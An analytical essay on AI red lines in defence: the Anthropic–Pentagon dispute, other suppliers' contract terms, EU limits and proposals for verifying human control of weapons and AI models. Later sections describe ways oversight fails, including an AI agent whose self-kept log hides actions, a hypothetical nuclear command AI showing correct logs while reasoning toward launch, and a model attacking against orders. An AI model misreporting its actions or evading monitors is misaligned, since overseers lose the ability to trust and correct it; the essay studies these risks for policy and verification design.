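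In five seconds, an operator could notice that something is wrong on the screen, but could hardly check a satellite image against another database. Some participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment followed bad advice even with more time. The commanders who could waive the delay would also be the ones under the most pressure to act quickly. Still, an inspector can test whether software enforces a delay, whereas no one can test for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

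ARI's second proposal is more promising. Before winning a contract, a company would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also document the tests it ran, representative training data, suitable uses and known ways the system fails. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform worse on images of Russia or Germany. A buyer who learns this beforehand can still demand that the model be trained further or buy something else. Once a system is in service, units depend on it, and adding safeguards becomes much harder.

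### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For more than a year, Anthropic's contract terms included two limits that the Pentagon's own rules lacked. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

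Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection. Its objection to mass surveillance was more permanent, because it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It also argued that AI makes mass surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

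#### The demand

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department wanted the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had expected, at a meeting in December, that the department would call them in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The district court found no evidence that the company wanted such a role beyond its two usage limits. But even an occasional exception by telephone would be awkward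 in a war, and it also means Anthropic's limits were less absolute than a red line is supposed to be.

Michael was also troubled by a conversation in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

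On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

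#### The measures

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Claude was still running inside Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

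The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

#### Two courts, two laws

| | Procurement statute of 2010 (section 3252) | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
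| The risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required, according to the majority |
| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's opinions? | Yes | No, the reason was its refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

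In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's only rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and relied on the risk that a future version might contain sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but she also struck down the ban on contractors and blocked the agencies from carrying out the president's order.

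The appeals court considered a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts with noble intentions. The judges considered those intentions irrelevant because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the old version for ever. Reuters's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also took seriously what they called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

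The courts' rulings differ more than their views of the facts. Anthropic can't interfere with a model already running on a military network, but it decides how to train the next one. Whether that makes the company a security risk depends largely on which definition applies, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. This is the ruling's most important consequence for red lines, because suppliers considering their own limits now know what they could lose. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business.

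On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

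Other parts of the government have moved closer to the company. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break and later published parts of it. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

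This clause is weaker than it sounds because the contract adds little to what was already Pentagon policy. That policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for human judgment and allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. However, OpenAI says the agreement is tied to the rules as they stood at signing, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract.

OpenAI's wording on surveillance is stronger, at least since the company revised it after public criticism. It bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. This is broader than a ban on mass surveillance because it also covers the deliberate tracking of one person. But if a programme targets foreigners and incidentally collects data on Americans, that collection could still pass as unintentional.

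Other contracts are less public. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February, and Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If that is accurate, the contract gives Google no means of enforcing those limits.

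### Mass surveillance as a red line

Unlike the other limits, the surveillance limit applies mainly outside war, to a government's treatment of its own population. Much of the surveillance people fear is already illegal in the United States. For example, the government generally needs a warrant to listen to an American's calls. The limit matters for information that agencies can obtain lawfully but until recently lacked the staff to analyse.

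| Use | Existing US law | Effect of Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to one suspect's phone calls | Generally needs a warrant | None, because this is targeted |
| Getting a suspect's location history from a phone company | Generally needs a warrant since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018 | None, for the same reason |
| Buying location data on millions of American phones and working out where each owner sleeps, prays and protests | No clear requirement for a warrant | Forbids using Claude for it |
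| Scoring all the residents of a city by their public posts | Reading public posts is mostly lawful, but punishing people for their opinions is not | Forbids using Claude for it |
| Doing the same to the population of another country | Few protections for foreigners abroad | None, because the limit covers only Americans |

The purchase of location data is the clearest gap. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling required a warrant for data bought from brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not. AI has made this old legal gap much more dangerous. The data used to be of limited use without people to read it, but an AI agent could go through a million location histories and write a short file on each person.

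The word "mass" still needs a definition. After a bombing, investigators might ask an AI agent to examine all 10,000 phones that were nearby. Most people would probably accept this if the agent discarded the innocent owners' data afterwards, and object if it kept a file on each of them. A better rule might forbid building profiles of people who aren't suspected of anything, unless a judge approves an exception. Legislation can specify rules in this much detail, but contracts seldom do.

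#### The EU's limits on police

The EU's AI Act, for example, has since February 2025 banned scoring people by their social behaviour when this leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to that behaviour. It also bans indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and predicting solely from someone's profile or personality that they will commit a crime.

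Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes

Even then, national law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results. This is closer to a working red line than anything in the American contracts, because someone outside the police makes the decision and a refusal is binding.

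The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A police force would break the law by scanning a crowd for people with unpaid fines, but an intelligence service might be exempt if it scanned the same crowd for national security reasons. If an army lends a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The exclusion is broadest where governments have the most powerful tools, and it gives them an incentive to describe monitoring a protest as a security matter.

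Human rights law limits some government uses of AI. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester in the Moscow metro. But such rulings come years after the surveillance, and Russia had already left the Council of Europe.

Constantin (2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*) thinks the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not happen in the same way in Europe. But the AI Act would have given a supplier little support, since both of Anthropic's limits concerned a defence customer.

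### What a supplier can see and switch off

A contract restrains a customer only if the supplier can find out about a violation and do something about it. On classified networks, Anthropic could do little of either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts about Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, as undisputed or unrebutted:

- Anthropic cannot read the prompts that the Pentagon enters.
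- A monitor gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.
- Once a model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down.
- The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model themselves before they approve it.

If an officer had used Claude to compile files on a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all. The best evidence for this is the episode over the raid in Venezuela, in which an Anthropic executive had to ask a contractor about it. That question later became part of the case against the company.

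The supplier has more influence over the longer term. It can train the next model to refuse certain requests, or decline to deliver that model. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. The threat to withhold an upgrade becomes more serious as military users come to depend on frequent upgrades, which is why the appeals court gave little weight to the absence of a kill switch. But this leverage is slow and untargeted. It can't stop a particular strike, and the supplier may not know that it has a reason to use it.

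OpenAI says that it kept more control by running its models only in the cloud with its own safety systems and by involving employees with security clearances. That could let it notice patterns of misuse that Anthropic would have missed. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". Both he and OpenAI have an interest in defending their positions, and outsiders have no good way to judge between them without published records of what OpenAI's staff can see or have blocked.

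A more enforceable contract would specify what happens after a violation and give the supplier, or preferably an independent auditor with a security clearance, access to usage records. The Pentagon is unlikely to accept these terms from a company it can replace.

### Who should set the limits

The argument for letting elected governments set the limits starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's budget, but company executives such as Amodei are unelected. A military would also struggle to plan an operation if it depended on five suppliers that each forbade different uses. And a company that can forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons could later forbid its use in defending an unpopular ally.

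Thayer (2026) makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling an essential system and then reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders can't know whether it will be available when they need it.

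Suppliers can answer that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses. Few people would accuse an aircraft maker of taking over military command if it warned that a plane was unsafe above a certain speed. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is similar, since the company based it on how its models behave in tests. The comparison fits the limit on surveillance less well because that limit is a moral judgment, but companies may also decline work for moral reasons. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting as individuals.

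Lin's ruling and Thayer's statement agree, rightly, that a government should be free to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and that the company should be free to keep those terms and lose the sale. Punishing the company by excluding it from all defence work is harder to defend, because suppliers that fear such exclusion will stop mentioning limits, including those that concern safety.

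Hegseth's appeal to elected government also supports a conclusion he did not draw, that Congress should set the limits. "All lawful uses" is a reasonable standard where legislators have decided what is lawful. For autonomous weapons and purchased data, Congress has mostly left the question open, so under this standard the department that wants to use the system decides. Congress could pass laws requiring a minimum of human control and a warrant for bulk data. These would bind every supplier equally and remain in force when the Pentagon changes AI systems.

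## Verifying that a human made the decision

Even if Congress required human control by law, Russia and China could not check whether American commanders obeyed, and the United States could not check whether theirs did. Rivals who agreed on such a rule would want evidence that didn't depend on each other's word.

### Why human control is hard to observe

Arms inspectors have had to tell lookalike weapons apart before. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

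The same drone, with the same camera and missile, can attack when an operator orders it to or when its own computer picks a target, and only the software differs. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann doubts that any army would let foreigners read that software. Even if one did, he writes in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), it could quickly upload a different version after the inspection. Some weapons may not need an update. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that its AI carries out, depending on the mission.

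The best evidence of a human decision is also secret. Footage of an attack reveals how good the sensor is, and the time an officer took to approve the attack reveals how fast the army works. If outsiders watched live, some of this information could reach the enemy during the fighting.

A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and mounting points. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already own armed drones. He quotes an American government commission that called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

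Altmann and his colleague Mark Gubrud largely accept this about the weapons. They propose instead to verify, after each attack, that a person controlled it.

### What an inspector could examine

| Evidence | What it could show | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents and software registers | Whether engineers built the weapon to wait for a command | Install different software later |
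| Operator screens and controls | What a person sees, and what they must do to attack | Use another console in wartime |
| Exercises and tests | Whether troops practise attacking without approval | Behave differently when observers are present |
| Communication links | Whether an operator could have reached the weapon | Keep the link but ignore it |
| Engagement records | Who ordered a particular attack, and when | Leave some attacks unrecorded |

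Design documents are most useful if they describe the installed software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system together with the state of its AI model, and tying the legal weapons review to that registered state. An inspector could then at least notice that a drone is running a version nobody reviewed. The proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, and its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone.

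In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggest requiring the operator to take an unmistakable action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to open fire. They complain that the Pentagon's directive relies on a human operator's "selection" of targets without explaining what this means in practice. If the operator's screen shows only one group of possible targets, saying "Go" might be enough.

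Exercises may be the hardest evidence to hide. Gubrud and Altmann expect that any autonomous weapon powerful enough to matter would need so much testing in its autonomous mode that other countries would probably notice. The argument was stronger in 2013, when developing an autonomous weapon required a large programme. A small company can now test target-recognition software in simulation or on a few cheap drones in a field.

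A communication link is only weak evidence that a human is controlling a weapon, but the lack of one is strong evidence that no one is controlling it in flight. A weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator must be choosing its own target or flying to one that someone set beforehand. Behaviour in battle can also reveal that a state's weapons are acting without human control. Altmann mentions reactions too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

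States could also declare which weapons they own. Altmann models this on European agreements under which governments exchange photographs and technical data on their tanks and aircraft. He would also require states to admit observers to exercises and inspectors to bases. A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives inspectors a list to check, and any drone type that appears in a war but not on the list would need an explanation.

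### The sealed-record scheme of 2013

Gubrud and Altmann drafted their scheme for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want autonomous weapons banned. The scheme assumes a treaty that requires a human decision for every use of force by a robotic weapon, and an international organisation to implement it. Systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles could be exempt if a person supervises them.

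1. Each state registers its remotely operated weapons. Technicians fit every control console with a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to inspection by everyone. The weapon can carry one too.
2. For each attack, the state records what the operator saw on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The record includes codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
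3. A computer turns the part of the record just before and during the attack order into a short code called a hash. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the order.
4. The console sends the hash and its time stamp to the glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
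6. If there is good reason to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record of that attack and checks it against the hash.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or a film. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a film from its code, or to make a second film with the same code.

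A state can therefore commit to a record r without showing it, by handing over only the record's hash, h = H(r). Months later, the state produces a file r′. The inspectors calculate H(r′) and accept the file only if the result equals h. If someone has cut two seconds of video, the hashes will not match. A very short record needs random data added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess its contents and test each guess against h.

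The time stamps add another check, because an order issued after the weapon fired cannot have caused the shot. If the weapon's glass box contains the console's code, the weapon and console were in contact at about the time of the attack.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the computer sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. A program could press the button while the camera feed showed old footage of an officer's hands, and generative AI has made convincing fakes much easier to produce than they were in 2013. The fake would have to be ready when the weapon fired and fit the data from the weapon. Inspections of the boxes should make this harder, but Altmann himself says that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating.

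Secrecy is also a little harder to protect than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. They say a thief who stole the database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show how many attacks a force made and when. A state that wanted to reveal the video but hide its sensor data would need a separate hash for each part, because inspectors can check a single hash only against the entire file.

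### Later versions and newer proposals

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) adds the possibility of random checks to those based on suspicion. The sealed records might also link an attack to a place, which the original scheme did not do.

Altmann's 2024 version covers drones that destroy themselves on impact. Such a drone would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would calculate both hashes. States would hand over the original records months later, though probably not much more than a year later. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. The glass boxes still need development and testing.

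The scheme fits the Geneva text of September 2026 poorly, because that text allows people to control a weapon through limits they set earlier. A drone that searches a valley for three hours might comply even if nobody orders it to fire, so the glass box would have no order to record. Before launch, an adapted scheme could seal the mission file, including the permitted area, target types and time limit. Inspectors could later compare those limits with where and when the drone attacked.

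The Geneva text does not require even a basic trail of evidence, because negotiators removed the reference to traceability before adoption. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the reference had already been dropped once, from an earlier draft.

#### Proposals from AI researchers

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers moving the check into the drone's own AI chip. A tamper-resistant processor beside the chip could prove to other states that the drone's settings require a human decision. A stricter version would stop the chip from running under any other settings. The stricter version could prevent a forbidden attack, while sealed records would expose it months later.

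Aarne and Petrie call the idea "quite speculative". Nobody knows how to translate "a human decided" into a rule a chip can check. An army could also swap in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out, and foreign inspectors could hardly rule this out without learning how the drone works.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a voluntary international consortium that would set standards for testing military AI and coordinate audits. Governments would test their own weapons with their own staff. This makes the plan easier for them to accept, but much less useful to a neighbouring state that distrusts them. Fujimoto and Benz want several parties to do the checking. States would first agree which model weights, code, training data and logs they can open to inspection, using methods that protect secrets. Fujimoto and Benz propose this as a research programme because the necessary tools don't exist.

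The most practical of the new work concerns office software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a company's claim that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Nobody can check this claim until the company specifies the policy, the emails and dates it covers, the records needed to decide whether the claim is true, and who writes each record. An auditor can then conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

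Zhao shows that it takes far more evidence to support the claim that every email was approved than to contradict it. A single unapproved email contradicts the claim, provided the list of approvals is complete, but an auditor must account for every email to support it. Similarly, one proven violation is enough to show that a red line was crossed, while no number of good records can fully confirm that it was respected.

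### How many records to open

Random checks can still give a good idea of how often a state cheats. Suppose that a share f of its recorded attacks lacked a human decision, and inspectors open n records at random. The chance that any one record is clean is 1 − f, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of attacks without a human decision | 30 records opened | 100 records opened | 300 records opened |
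|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | almost 100% |

A random sample needs roughly 3/f records to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation, where f is the fraction of records with violations. The sample size hardly depends on the total number of attacks if that total is much larger than the sample, so the method takes relatively little work in a big war. If f is 1 per cent, the sample is about 300 records, which is about 2 per cent of the roughly 13,500 strikes in the American campaign against Iran. Aarne and Petrie use the same arithmetic for spot checks on newly made chips.

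In a campaign of that size, a violation rate of 1 per cent means 135 attacks without a human decision, and the state would pass the inspection one time in twenty. If there were only 13 or 14 such attacks, it would pass about three times in four. Because sampling works well for exposing regular violations but often misses rare ones, inspectors would also need the right to demand the record of a particular attack.

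The inspectors must choose the records after the state has sealed them, and they need a rule for missing records. Zhao would treat a lost record as a failure of record-keeping and leave the verdict open, because the approval may have existed. That is fair to a company whose server has crashed, but an army could exploit it by losing only the records that would show a violation. A treaty should therefore limit how many records a state can lose before it fails the inspection.

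The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only a share d of the bad records, f becomes f × d. With f at 1 per cent and d at one half, opening 300 records gives a 78 per cent chance of finding a violation instead of 95 per cent. If the bad records look just like the good ones, the chance is zero however many records inspectors open.

### Attacks that leave no record

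A state that plans to cheat can avoid sealing the evidence by attacking with drones that it never registered or whose recorders it has disabled. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the general rule that a cheater will target the check least likely to catch it, so the system is no more reliable than that check. Opening 3,000 records instead of 300 would not help if unregistered drones go unnoticed.

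Hashes can't reveal a gap between what an agent's log records and what the agent did. Zhao imagines an agent whose signed log passes every test but lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) on the software that runs an AI agent. A chain of hashes over the log that the software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

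Inspectors therefore need a second record that the attacker doesn't write. No single system captures every attack in a war the way a gateway can capture all of a company's email. The closest substitutes are satellite images, wreckage, witnesses and the other side's damage reports. Inspectors could check whether each crater has a matching hash in the sealed records, and whether each hash has a matching crater. They could also compare the number of missiles a unit has used with the number of attacks it recorded. These checks would work fairly well for attacks on buildings, but badly for a soldier killed in a trench, where nobody may know which drone hit him or whether someone was steering it.

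Jamming makes gaps in the record harder to interpret. If the enemy cuts the link, the console can't send its code to the weapon, so an honest state and a cheating one may produce the same incomplete record. A strict treaty would forbid the weapon to attack after losing contact, but few armies would accept that restriction because they want autonomy largely for that situation.

### A button pressed without judgement

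Even when a record is complete and genuine, the officer may have approved whatever the software proposed. This automation bias leaves little trace in a log. According to Zhao, even a full set of records cannot establish some things, including what the approver understood.

The records Gubrud and Altmann propose would provide better evidence that a human made the decision than a log of approvals would, because they include the images and data the officer saw. After the strike on the school in Minab, such a record could have shown whether anyone had a recent satellite photograph on the screen. It would also show how long the officer looked. A single approval after four seconds might have an innocent explanation, such as the officer having studied the target that morning, but a unit that approves 200 targets in four seconds each and never rejects one has stopped exercising judgement.

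Their standard for the decision is very strict. The commander must have enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Almost no attack planned with the Maven targeting system could meet that standard, and probably no large army would accept it. A looser standard would let the software choose what the commander sees. The software would make those choices hours before the attack, so a sealed record of the final minutes would miss them. States could also seal the history of the target file, including reports that the software discarded.

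Inspectors should be especially careful with logs written by the AI itself. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays correct authentication logs while its actual reasoning ignores an ally's message and moves towards recommending a launch. In this hypothetical case, an inspector who read only the displayed logs would find nothing wrong.

### A disputed strike on a power station

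Suppose a drone destroys the turbine hall of a power station that supplies both a radar and a city. The government that owned the station says the drone chose the target itself, but the attacker says an officer ordered the strike. Under the sealed-record scheme, the treaty organisation would look for a hash from the time of the strike and ask the attacker for the record.

| What the inspectors find | What follows |
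|---|---|
| The record matches its hash, and the order came before the shot | Someone at a registered console very probably ordered the attack |
| The record doesn't match its hash | The state changed the file or handed over the wrong one |
| The weapon fired before the order | The order didn't cause the attack |
| No hash exists for that time | Someone else attacked, or the state used an unrecorded weapon |
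| The state refuses to hand over the record | Nothing certain, but the refusal is itself a breach |

If the record of each attack had only a time stamp, an attacker that fired two missiles in the same minute might hand over the record of one when asked about the other. Sealing the location in the record as well, as Gubrud suggested, would prevent this.

A power station is a favourable case because everyone can see the damage and the exact time of the blackout is known. Even so, the best result for the attacker would establish only who gave the order, and not that the station was still supplying the radar or that the officer had considered the hospitals. The video might show a warning about the hospitals on the screen, which would help a court. The inspectors would need different evidence, and probably a different mandate, to decide whether the attack was lawful.

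### A cyber operation against the same station

Suppose an AI agent shuts down the generators through the station's control network. There is no drone to register and no wreckage with a serial number. The victim may not know for weeks which country was responsible, and an intelligence service that denies carrying out the operation won't hand over a record of it.

Within one government, Zhao's method suits cyber operations quite well. Before acting, the agent would need a permit for the exact action from a separate server. For the power station, the permit might allow it to open four specified breakers that night for no more than six hours. A gateway that the hacking unit doesn't control would log every command leaving the network, and an auditor could compare those commands with the permit. One permit could cover a defined group of actions, so an officer would not have to approve hundreds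 of small steps.

Zhao's reasoning depends on the people who run the server and the gateway being independent of the people who run the agent. Two departments of a company may be independent enough, but a foreign government would see two departments of the same defence ministry as one party. The only record the attacker doesn't write is the power company's log of the commands it received. That log can show what happened and when, but not whether a person approved the commands, and the attacker may have altered the log.

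*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control over autonomous cyber operations. The score combines five factors: how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict it, how well it can override it, whether it has time to intervene, and whether it can audit decisions afterwards. Auditing counts for only 10 per cent in the example weights, so a state could keep no usable records and still score 0.9 out of 1. That weight is much too low for outsiders, who can judge the other four factors only through records.

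For now, a rule requiring human approval of cyberattacks could restrain a government that audits itself, but other governments would have almost no way to verify that it was followed. A parliamentary audit committee whose members hold security clearances may be the strongest check available.

### Whether rules are worth having without full verification

Altmann explains why unverified bans can collapse. A state that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon could defeat an honest rival, so even honest states have a reason to keep some. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control without credible verification may do little for security. They add a problem that older treaties did not have. A government that sincerely promises restraint could not guarantee its own compliance, because it might deploy a language model that attacks against its orders.

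The usual reply is that states follow some unverified rules anyway. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. These examples are weaker than they look, because few generals think expanding bullets would win a war, while many expect autonomous drones to be decisive. Still, unverified agreements are common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control treaties have no oversight, although they consider such treaties fragile.

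Gubrud argues more convincingly that a check only has to make cheating unattractive. To cheat, a state that must seal its records would need a second, secret set of drones, with crews who will stay silent, and would risk exposure for a military benefit that may be small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes can help verify many kinds of rule, and Gubrud and Altmann would make reporting violations a legal duty for soldiers and citizens. A formal declaration also helps, because a technician who knows it is false has something definite to report. Whistleblowing works best in countries where the technician would not go to prison for it.

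The deterrence needed depends on how much a state could gain by cheating once. If a state secretly lets drones pick their own targets over a two-year war, it gains a little from each attack while its risk of discovery grows. But inspectors who open the records a year later are little threat to a state that plans to destroy its rival's air defences in one night with a thousand autonomous drones. Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but say that strategic threats may need stronger ones.

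Judging by nuclear arms control, waiting for a perfect system would also be a mistake. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with enough authority and precedent that states can close its gaps quickly once they want to. The November conference in Geneva gave no mandate for a treaty, as Jurist reported, so no international organisation is about to collect hashes. Altmann suggests states could start without one by giving their hashes to an intermediary both sides trust. Two friendly armies could test this in an exercise that includes a few deliberately autonomous attacks, to see how many the inspectors catch.

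## Verifying limits on AI models and computing hardware

Inspectors could check which AI models a state has trained and what its data centres are running, instead of using sealed engagement records to check individual attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper whose lead author is Mauricio Baker of RAND, sets out a detailed scheme for checking models and data centres. The scheme covers only large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

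Suppose rival states agree not to train large models on weapons data. Inspectors would have to establish four things about each state:

- It trained its declared models in the way it claims.
- Those models and their training data comply with the rule.
- Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- It has no hidden data centres.

### The six layers

The scheme has six sources of evidence, which its designers call layers. In principle, each could cover all four points by itself.

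| Layer | What it observes | What it could catch | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of the models, code and data a chip runs | Training on undeclared data, or a data centre running a different model from the declared one | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Tamper with the chips, or build in a secret flaw at the factory |
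| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Analysis methods are missing, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Encrypt the traffic and withhold the key |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals, combined with re-running samples of the declared work | Large hidden jobs | Laboratory tests | Hide a job within the margin of error, or fake the declared results |
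| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Any violation that enough people know about | Could start soon | Use a few loyal people and watch them closely |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | The same | Could start soon | Pick staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Any violation, including hidden data centres | In use for other treaties | Good counter-intelligence |

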